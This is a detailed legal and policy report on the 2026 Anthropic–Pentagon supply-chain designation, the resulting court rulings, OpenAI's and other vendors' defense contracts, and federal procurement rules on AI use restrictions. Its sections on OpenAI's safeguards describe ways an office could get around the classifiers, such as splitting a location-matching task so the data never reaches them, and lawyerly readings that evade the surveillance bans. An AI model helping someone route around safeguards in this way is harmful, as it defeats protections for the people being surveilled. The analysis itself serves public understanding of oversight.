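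Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it asked for. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He gave the department up to six months to switch suppliers. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that neither the department nor the White House had yet contacted the company directly about the state of the negotiations.

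Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and the department designated Anthropic under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code is narrower and protects the department's own supply chain, while section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement. Congress requires challenges to section 4713 exclusions to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9.

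Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. The appeals court considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

The department's best argument is that suppliers shouldn't make military decisions. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and officials who answer to voters decide what to do within those limits. A supplier that bans a lawful use makes part of that decision itself, although nobody elected it and it doesn't bear the consequences if an operation fails. The problem would grow if every AI company had its own list of banned uses, because an officer would have to know which model was inside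 each system and what its developer forbade. A vague term such as "mass surveillance" could also make the officer hesitate over something the law clearly allows.

Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI is unreliable if it keeps control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the department uncertain what it can do.

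Anthropic had different reasons for each ban. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei told the department that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to.

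Anthropic's argument about weapons is a weaker reason for a contractual ban than its argument about surveillance. A supplier that doubts its product can warn the customer, and the department could run its own tests of Claude and decide whether to accept the risk. If later models become reliable enough, Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons ban will no longer apply. Better models would not weaken the surveillance argument and might strengthen it, because a more capable model can monitor more people. To rebut that argument, the department would have to show that the law already prevents the abuses Anthropic feared, or that only Congress should decide whether to prevent them.

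Anthropic couldn't stop an operation, and the department was free to buy from someone else, so "veto" is a misleading word for Anthropic's power. But an agency that keeps its promises has to treat a contractual ban as a real limit. Switching suppliers would take time, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help. After the designations, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took.

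### The ruling in California

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She had to decide whether the government could punish Anthropic in this way after the company insisted on the bans. Both sides agreed that the department could choose its own AI supplier, so she did not have to decide whether it should have accepted the bans.

Lin held that the measures were illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could then defend itself by proving it would have taken them anyway. Lin found that Amodei's public explanation of the bans was protected, even though it concerned a contract under negotiation. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic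 was using the talks for public relations and becoming more hostile in the press.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the bans had been in place for years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearance. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also pointed out that the government's case was inconsistent, since its lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented the designation, and Anthropic's refusal to sign could not by itself explain why the department acted.

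Lin also found that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first explaining why or letting it respond. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that required advance notice for Hesai, which the government had labeled a Chinese military company. The department had shown no emergency that would justify skipping advance notice.

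Advance notice might have changed the result because the department's main fear was mistaken. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Lin found that the company had no access to deployed models. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17 but left it out of another a week later. By the summer, the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin answered that the department could test a new version and decline to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

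That left the contract terms. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. Michael thought Anthropic's terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". Lin disagreed, holding that the law targets covert acts, not positions a supplier takes openly in negotiations. She reasoned that Michael's reading would let the secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

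The department also broke its own procedures. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Lin treated the email as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

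Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, but the department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a company that imposes no use restrictions. Her ruling therefore protects a supplier from this kind of punishment for insisting on restrictions, but does not require the customer to accept them.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) had reported after the May hearing that Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. They also suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of Anthropic might justify the exclusion.

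Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk more broadly than section 3252. It covers what "any person" may do, not only an adversary. Its list of threats includes sabotage and malicious functions, but ends with the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

Katsas, who wrote for the majority, attributed the risk to how Anthropic builds Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit opinion, the company has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, had explained that this training teaches Claude to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. A model trained that way might refuse some lawful surveillance work even if no contract term forbade it.

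Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. These incidents probably included the refusals at the CDC, though those came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. He also wrote that the dispute over an overseas operation, apparently the Venezuela raid, had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had given that dispute little weight.

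Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't reach deployed models. The department will fall behind if it never updates Claude, and when it does update, it has to accept whatever behavior Anthropic has trained into the new version.

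Nor did it matter that Anthropic had good intentions. The definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Taken literally, that reasoning could apply to every AI company, because training is how any developer gets a model to do anything. The department singled out Anthropic because it had refused the "all lawful uses" term. A defender of the ruling could say the refusal was good evidence of how future versions of Claude would behave, since a company that insists on forbidding a use may well train its next model to decline it. Lin had seen no basis for inferring from an open disagreement that Anthropic would become a saboteur. But on the majority's reading, the possibility that a later Claude would openly refuse a task was enough, even without any fear of sabotage.

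The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The majority and Lin disagreed partly because she was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, which were broader and more openly hostile than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. Even so, the two courts disagreed about why the department turned against Anthropic in the same week.

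The majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to give Anthropic notice and hear its response after the exclusion instead of before. The department had sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response on June 3. Because that response had not changed his mind, Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

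| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating the product, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after delivery, and the department tests new versions | Continues through the training of new versions |
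| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

Judge Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a general word in a list from the words around it. Because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", she thought it covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to include a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

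In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority's reading, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

### The choice between a clause and a safeguard

Lin's reasoning favors a supplier that relies on contract terms alone. The department's original case failed because Anthropic could not interfere with Claude after delivery. If the company had kept the ability to shut Claude down remotely to enforce its bans, Michael's warning about a shutdown during an operation would have had some basis. Anthropic's inability to enforce the surveillance ban therefore helped it in court but also made the ban easier for the department to ignore.

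Lin read section 3252 as covering only covert acts, so a supplier could probably also use openly disclosed safeguards. If the department finds in testing that a model refuses certain surveillance requests, it can reject the model before installing it. A safeguard that the supplier controls remotely would be riskier because the department could not fully test what the supplier might do later.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes both contractual restrictions and trained refusals risky for a supplier. Anthropic's two bans were only contractual, and the department excluded the company for insisting on them. A supplier might instead sign an "any lawful use" clause and train its model to refuse the uses it objects to. The supplier could argue that the clause permits the department to try any lawful use but doesn't promise that the model will perform it. This would avoid a public fight over contract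 terms, but the training could still be "manipulation" under the majority's definition. The supplier's protection would then depend largely on the department not wanting to invoke the law.

A model's refusal would be harder to describe as a supply-chain risk if the department had tested it and agreed to it in the contract. OpenAI's agreement with the department, reached as Anthropic's talks collapsed, combines an "all lawful purposes" term with technical safeguards. But Katsas was concerned with future versions, so approval of one model might not cover the next. The supplier would need to specify which safeguards it could keep in later models, and the department would have to accept them.

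Under Henderson's reading, honesty matters most. A supplier could write its limits into the contract or train them into the model, as long as it told the customer. Even she might object to a hidden safeguard like the one Anthropic briefly planned for Fable 5. If a supplier had put a similar safeguard in a military model, the department could have argued that this was the kind of deception the law was meant to prevent.

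Insisting on a clause can also be expensive. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its direct agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. The estimate includes the effects of measures that Lin later struck down, so the remaining exclusion should cost less. Another supplier deciding whether to object to "any lawful use" still has to consider much more than the loss of one contract.

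A private customer that disliked Anthropic's terms could ordinarily only buy elsewhere, but the department could also keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Section 4713 allows an agency to bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier, so even a defense contractor that was happy with Anthropic's restrictions could not keep Claude in a product it sold to the department. This was the reverse of a flow-down clause, because the customer at the end of the chain used its own contracts to remove the developer.

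Once the department has replaced Claude, neither contractual restrictions on Claude's use nor safeguards built into it make any difference, so the choice between them matters mainly during the transition.

### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions and Lin's ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company says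 the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. But full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, and even if this one does, the section 4713 exclusion could remain in force while it decides.

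The government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides asked to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her final decision in August. A final judgment normally replaces a temporary injunction, so the government would have to challenge the August judgment to undo Lin's ruling.

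## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and its reliance on technical safeguards

On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. The two sides had begun negotiating only two days earlier, according to thezvi. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic had refused, but it announced "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and added a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It expected to enforce these limits largely through technical safeguards that it would run itself.

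OpenAI published several paragraphs of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and two more sentences on March 2.

### What the published clauses allow

The main clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use fits operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department's lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and thezvi concludes from OpenAI's public statements that the company trusts them to do so. The clause doesn't identify the protocols, so OpenAI could argue that they include its own safeguards, and the department could reply that the phrase means military procedures.

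The agreement's next sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security law expert, argues that this adds very little. The writers know of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The relevant policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and the department can rewrite the directive. The sentence also covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those that law, regulation or department policy requires a human to approve, so it is narrower than the red line OpenAI announced.

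The original paragraph on surveillance also relies on existing law. It requires the department to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the main statutes and executive order on intelligence when it handles private information for intelligence work. It allows domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who objected that words like "unconstrained" do not amount to a complete prohibition and leave leaders with options.

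Amodei made a more specific objection in a television interview described in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. He pointed out that the government can legally buy commercial datasets about Americans and analyze them with AI, which he said was "just never useful before the era of AI".

The sentences added on March 2 address this. The first forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" to spy on "U.S. persons and nationals" at home. The second records the department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using commercially acquired personal information. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that a ban on using commercial datasets this way goes beyond current law, if both sides apply it in good faith. Because of the words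 "intentionally" and "deliberate", the restrictions probably don't cover data about Americans that analysts pick up while studying foreigners.

OpenAI also announced that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but OpenAI did not include this affirmation in the contract language it quoted. Excluding an agency is easier to check than banning surveillance, because an agency either has access or doesn't. However, other offices in the department can also analyze data about Americans. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models. The official did not name the participating companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them or has signed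 a further agreement.

In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the original terms as an "any lawful use" standard conditioned on existing legal authorities. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to those authorities as they stood at signing, even if the government later loosens them. In the version of the article published by Washington Technology, Tillipman finds limited support for this claim. The published contract text gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for the other authorities, and whether later changes to the directive would apply depends on wording OpenAI has not released.

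Restating the law in the contract may still give OpenAI an additional remedy. Tillipman explains that the company generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but could treat the same conduct as a breach of its contract.

### What remains unpublished

OpenAI has not published a definition of "surveillance", the procedure for resolving disputes, or the clause that gives it control over its safeguards. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, September 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents include an amendment dated February 27 with a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The section might set out OpenAI's right to monitor use, or only the department's own supervision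 of the system.

Another document caused a dispute over what OpenAI had signed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract version numbered P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI says the department proposed the clause in a draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the final agreement doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the clause was the signed version, then hours later told the publication to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since drafts often share a number with the final version, but none of the released documents is labeled a draft.

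Even if OpenAI is right, the department at one point wanted a model that rarely refused, so the missing terms on who controls the safeguards are especially important.

### The safeguards OpenAI describes

OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, and the company does not supply copies for "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the safety stack, including classifiers it can update, and says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promises to keep the models' safety training in place. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are supposed to stay "in the loop".

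If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has tools that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. It could discover a forbidden use without a leak or a report from the department, and it could change a classifier without training a replacement model and waiting for the department to install it.

Running a service for classified work still differs from running ChatGPT for the public. Reuters reported on March 17 that OpenAI would sell its models to defense and other agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't explain where the logs are kept or how many of its employees can read them. Secrecy rules might also keep its cleared staff, like Anthropic's engineers, from telling their managers what they saw.

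The cleared engineers may have little to do with enforcement. According to The Intercept, the February 27 amendment describes them as helping government employees put the system into use, including in "warfighting support settings". An engineer in that role could notice a violation, but would work alongside the people whose requests need checking. The expert consulted for Astral Codex Ten doubted that the department would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully in the loop on sensitive work.

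OpenAI accused other labs of having "reduced or removed" their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. It did not name these labs, but it presented its own agreement as having more guardrails than Anthropic's. The comparison is partly fair, since Judge Lin later found that Anthropic could not monitor or enforce its policy. But Claude Gov could still refuse requests, so Anthropic had not removed every safeguard.

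Keeping the model in the cloud also does less to prevent its use in weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten replied that a model on a distant server can steer a weapon, just as a human pilot can fly a drone remotely. An unnamed source quoted by The Verge and summarized by Glover said that much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, takes place in the cloud. So does mass surveillance, because of the amount of data involved. Cloud deployment lets OpenAI run safeguards, but those safeguards still have to detect prohibited uses.

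### Whether OpenAI may block a lawful use

The agreement lets the department use the model for every lawful purpose, while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack. The two conflict if a classifier blocks a request that the department considers lawful. Tillipman asks which provision would then control, and whether the department has a right to demand that OpenAI remove the block. The published language doesn't answer either question.

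Tillipman argues that if OpenAI's discretion is as broad as the company claims, its control over the cloud deployment and safeguards could restrict the government more in practice than the clauses Anthropic wanted. Anthropic asked the department to promise not to do two things, and would have had to trust it to keep that promise. OpenAI can make its system reject a request without proving to a court that the request breaks a contract term. Tillipman considers this ironic because the department's complaint about Anthropic was that a private company should not constrain the military.

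Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, gave an explanation for the department's apparent change of mind in a post quoted by Glover. She described the department's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not try to govern operations through usage policies. She added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

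Mulligan's account fits poorly with the "minimal refusal rates" clause, although the department may have dropped that demand in the deal. It also differs from how both sides in the Anthropic talks reportedly understood similar wording. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that they believed an "all legal use" term would make it unlawful to design safeguards that refused legal and otherwise safe requests. If that reading is right, OpenAI would need an express exception before it could deliberately block lawful surveillance. The March 2 sentences may give it one for some uses of purchased data, because a safeguard that enforces a contractual ban blocks only what the contract already forbids.

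OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards also allows it to weaken them. The published text doesn't oblige it to keep any particular classifier running, and the people a classifier would protect have no say in the decision. A promise from the department would at least remain in the contract until both sides agreed to remove it. The department has considerable influence over a supplier that wants to renew its contract, and after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI has reason to avoid a confrontation over a blocked request.

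Mulligan also argued, according to The Decoder, that critics who distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts cannot expect Anthropic's restrictions to hold either. She has a point about a customer willing to break its promises, since neither contract would stop it. But if a customer keeps its promises while interpreting them in its own favor, an explicit exclusion leaves it less room than a clause that permits whatever the law allows. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, replied to critics that the company was "not looking for loopholes", but conceded that much would depend on the details.

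### Linking purchased location data to names

Suppose an office in the department buys location records that phone apps collected in an American city, with each phone identified by a number. The office also buys a marketing list of residents' names and addresses, then asks a model to work out where each phone is at night and match the phone to a name. OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies doesn't apply, because the office isn't one.

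Its lawyers would probably call the project lawful because the data is commercially available. Astral Codex Ten notes that a 2018 Supreme Court decision protects certain cell phone location data, but the lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover records the government has bought.

Anthropic's terms would prohibit the project if it counts as mass surveillance of Americans, which it seems to, since it would identify most of a city's residents. The negotiations also suggest that both sides thought the ban covered such work. According to thezvi, Anthropic offered near the end to allow some uses under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) as long as it didn't have to help analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, but the department insisted on that analysis.

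OpenAI's March 2 language is more specific about purchased data, and an ordinary reader would probably think it forbids the project. Carson, playing what he called an "evil" general counsel, showed how a lawyer could get around it. The contract cites FISA, where "surveillance" concerns the interception of communications, so the lawyer could argue that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, while the office wants only a single match for each phone. Carson thought the department might adopt such a reading but did not predict that it would.

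The table shows what happens to the request in each system. The Claude Gov entries are based on Lin's findings about what Anthropic could see and control, and the OpenAI entries are based on the company's description. Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what those sources say.

| Step | Claude Gov | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the request | The office, and the department or its contractor if they check the records (inferred). Anthropic does not | The office and OpenAI's classifiers. Cleared OpenAI staff may see it if a classifier flags it (inferred) |
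| Who decides whether it is allowed | The department's lawyers, if anyone asks them (inferred) | The department's lawyers at first (inferred), but OpenAI decides what its classifiers block |
| What can stop it | A refusal by the model | A refusal by the model or a block by a classifier |
| What follows a disagreement | Anthropic can object or refuse to supply the next model, but cannot turn this one off | OpenAI can keep the block or try to terminate the contract, subject to unpublished terms |

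A classifier might miss the request because it resembles ordinary data work. A delivery company also matches coordinates to addresses, and the department has legitimate reasons to identify phones abroad. The coordinates would help the classifier here, since they show that the phones are in the United States. But the office could ask the model only for a program that matches two tables, then run it on its own computers, so the location records would never reach the classifier. These are inferences from how classifiers work elsewhere, because OpenAI has not released test results for its military safeguards.

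If the classifier blocks the request, the department must explain why the project is lawful and persuade OpenAI to lift the block, whereas Anthropic would have had to discover the project and then object. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but Tillipman notes that the notice period, any chance for the department to correct the problem, and the dispute procedure are undisclosed. OpenAI might have to restore the service while the dispute continues.

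### The agreement in use

Replacing Claude on classified networks took several months. Emil Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This included all the work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

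His comments suggest that OpenAI's models are in use for sensitive military work, but he did not say how often the safeguards block a request. OpenAI told The Intercept that its tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". This describes how the company intends the system to work. No public account so far describes a request that OpenAI blocked on a classified network, or a dispute over one.

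The department also offers ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the platform that Claude was supposed to join. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes that version as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Any refusals there would be weak evidence of how the safeguards handle intelligence work on a classified network.

### Google, xAI and the other vendors

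Google signed a deal for classified work in late April. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the deal amended an existing contract and gave the department access through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes contract language reported by The Information. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

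Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* say these limits have no legal weight. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), while OpenAI says it controls its own. If Google's filter blocked an office's request in the location-data example, the office could apparently ask Google to change the filter.

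On May 1, the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In a July letter to Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) listed them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald described their common standard as "any lawful use". Fortune (2026) also reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's and OpenAI's.

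| Company | Permitted use | Known limits | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Ban on deliberate domestic surveillance; weapons limits tied to law and policy | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | All lawful uses | Surveillance and weapons language, but no veto | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| xAI | Any lawful use | None published | Not published |
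| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | Any lawful use | None published | Not published |

The other contracts may still have limits despite the missing entries. Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the standard of "lawful operational use", and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released the contracts for those companies' classified work.

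The number of vendors may affect surveillance more than the wording of any one contract. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department's first priority was to have several. If OpenAI's model refuses a request, an office with access to Gemini or Grok could try one of them instead.

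## Federal procurement rules and transfers from one agency to another

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic negotiated individual clauses with the Department of War, but most federal software purchases involve much less bargaining. An agency usually orders a commercial product under rules that apply to every vendor. These rules determine which of the vendor's use restrictions become part of the contract, and they affect whether a restriction still applies when a second agency gets the model or its output.

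### How a vendor's terms enter a contract

The main rulebook for federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under FAR 12.212, agencies buy commercial software under the license the vendor customarily gives the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The Department of War has a similar rule in section 227.7202 of its supplement to the FAR (DFARS). If the department needs rights that the standard license doesn't give, it has to negotiate for them.

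The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the schedules, standing contracts that other agencies can order from. When the government buys this way, it typically gets only the rights in the vendor's standard commercial license, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

A developer's standard ban on surveillance can bind an agency that never discussed it. In 2018 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts, ruled in a dispute over translation software that CiyaSoft had sold to the Army. The board held that a commercial license can bind the government even if officials first see it when the software arrives, provided that the vendor offers other customers the same terms and the terms don't violate federal law.

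An agency can also decide that a license with a surveillance ban doesn't meet its needs, and ask for a different one. Hegseth in effect made that decision for the whole Department of War when he ordered that its AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. The default rule helps a developer mainly when the agency doesn't object to the license. The rule may apply less clearly to a hosted model, because the customer receives a service rather than a copy of the software.

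Procurement rules make some vendor terms unenforceable. For example, an agency can't promise to cover a vendor's unlimited future losses, because Congress has not provided the money. GSA's version of the standard commercial contract clause, GSAR 552.212-4, also overrides terms that renew a contract automatically, require binding arbitration without specific authorization, or let the vendor unilaterally suspend the government's rights when the contract doesn't otherwise allow it.

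None of these categories covers a limit on use, so a surveillance ban probably remains enforceable. But the rule against suspension takes away the vendor's quickest remedy. If a GSA vendor thinks an agency has broken the license, the vendor must file a claim and keep performing while the claim is pending.

Vendors also have less freedom to change their terms. A GSA vendor can make minor revisions after the government awards the contract, but a revision that reduces the government's rights needs the contracting officer's signature. A developer that discovers a new kind of misuse may be able to update the classifier on its hosted model the same day, but it needs the customer's agreement to add a ban to the contract. It can't get that agreement by having an analyst click "accept" on a new policy, because ordinary employees generally have no authority to change a federal contract.

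### Prototype agreements and custom models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the Department of War were other transaction agreements. Congress allows some agencies to use these for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules, so the FAR's default license and standard disputes clause apply only if the parties adopt them.

A developer can therefore ask for rights it would rarely get in an ordinary contract, such as permission to suspend the service during a dispute. But it can't rely on the FAR to bring in its standard terms, so it needs to write its use restrictions into the agreement or refer to them there. If the department later buys the finished product under a separate contract, the developer has to get the restrictions into that contract too.

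Different rules apply when the government pays for development. Under the Department of War's rules for noncommercial software, the department generally gets unlimited rights in a program it paid for entirely, which means it can use the program for any purpose and give it to anyone. If the company shared the cost, the department can normally use the program for any government purpose for five years, and without limit after that.

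A developer that trained a model with its own money doesn't lose control of the original because an agency later pays to customize it. Control of the customized version is harder to settle, because further training changes weights the developer already owns or controls. A draft clause that GSA published in March 2026 would give the government ownership of customized models and leave the base models to the vendor, but a customized model's file contains both the vendor's work and the customization. A developer that wants its surveillance ban to cover the customized model should say so in the contract.

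### GSA's March draft

GSA published that draft on March 6, a week after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called it surprising and noted that GSA released it through a routine update to its schedule contracts, without traditional rulemaking. The clause, 552.239-7001, covered contracts for AI capabilities.

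GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause took precedence over conflicting vendor terms, so a vendor's ban on lawful surveillance would have had no effect. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described the clause as overriding vendors' safety policies.

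The draft also limited behavioral safeguards. Under it, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. A refusal trained into the model could apparently stay, while a separate classifier that enforced the developer's usage policy probably could not. This would have given developers a reason to build their limits into the weights before selling the model. The rule would have been worst for an arrangement like OpenAI's, which relies on classifiers that the company can update.

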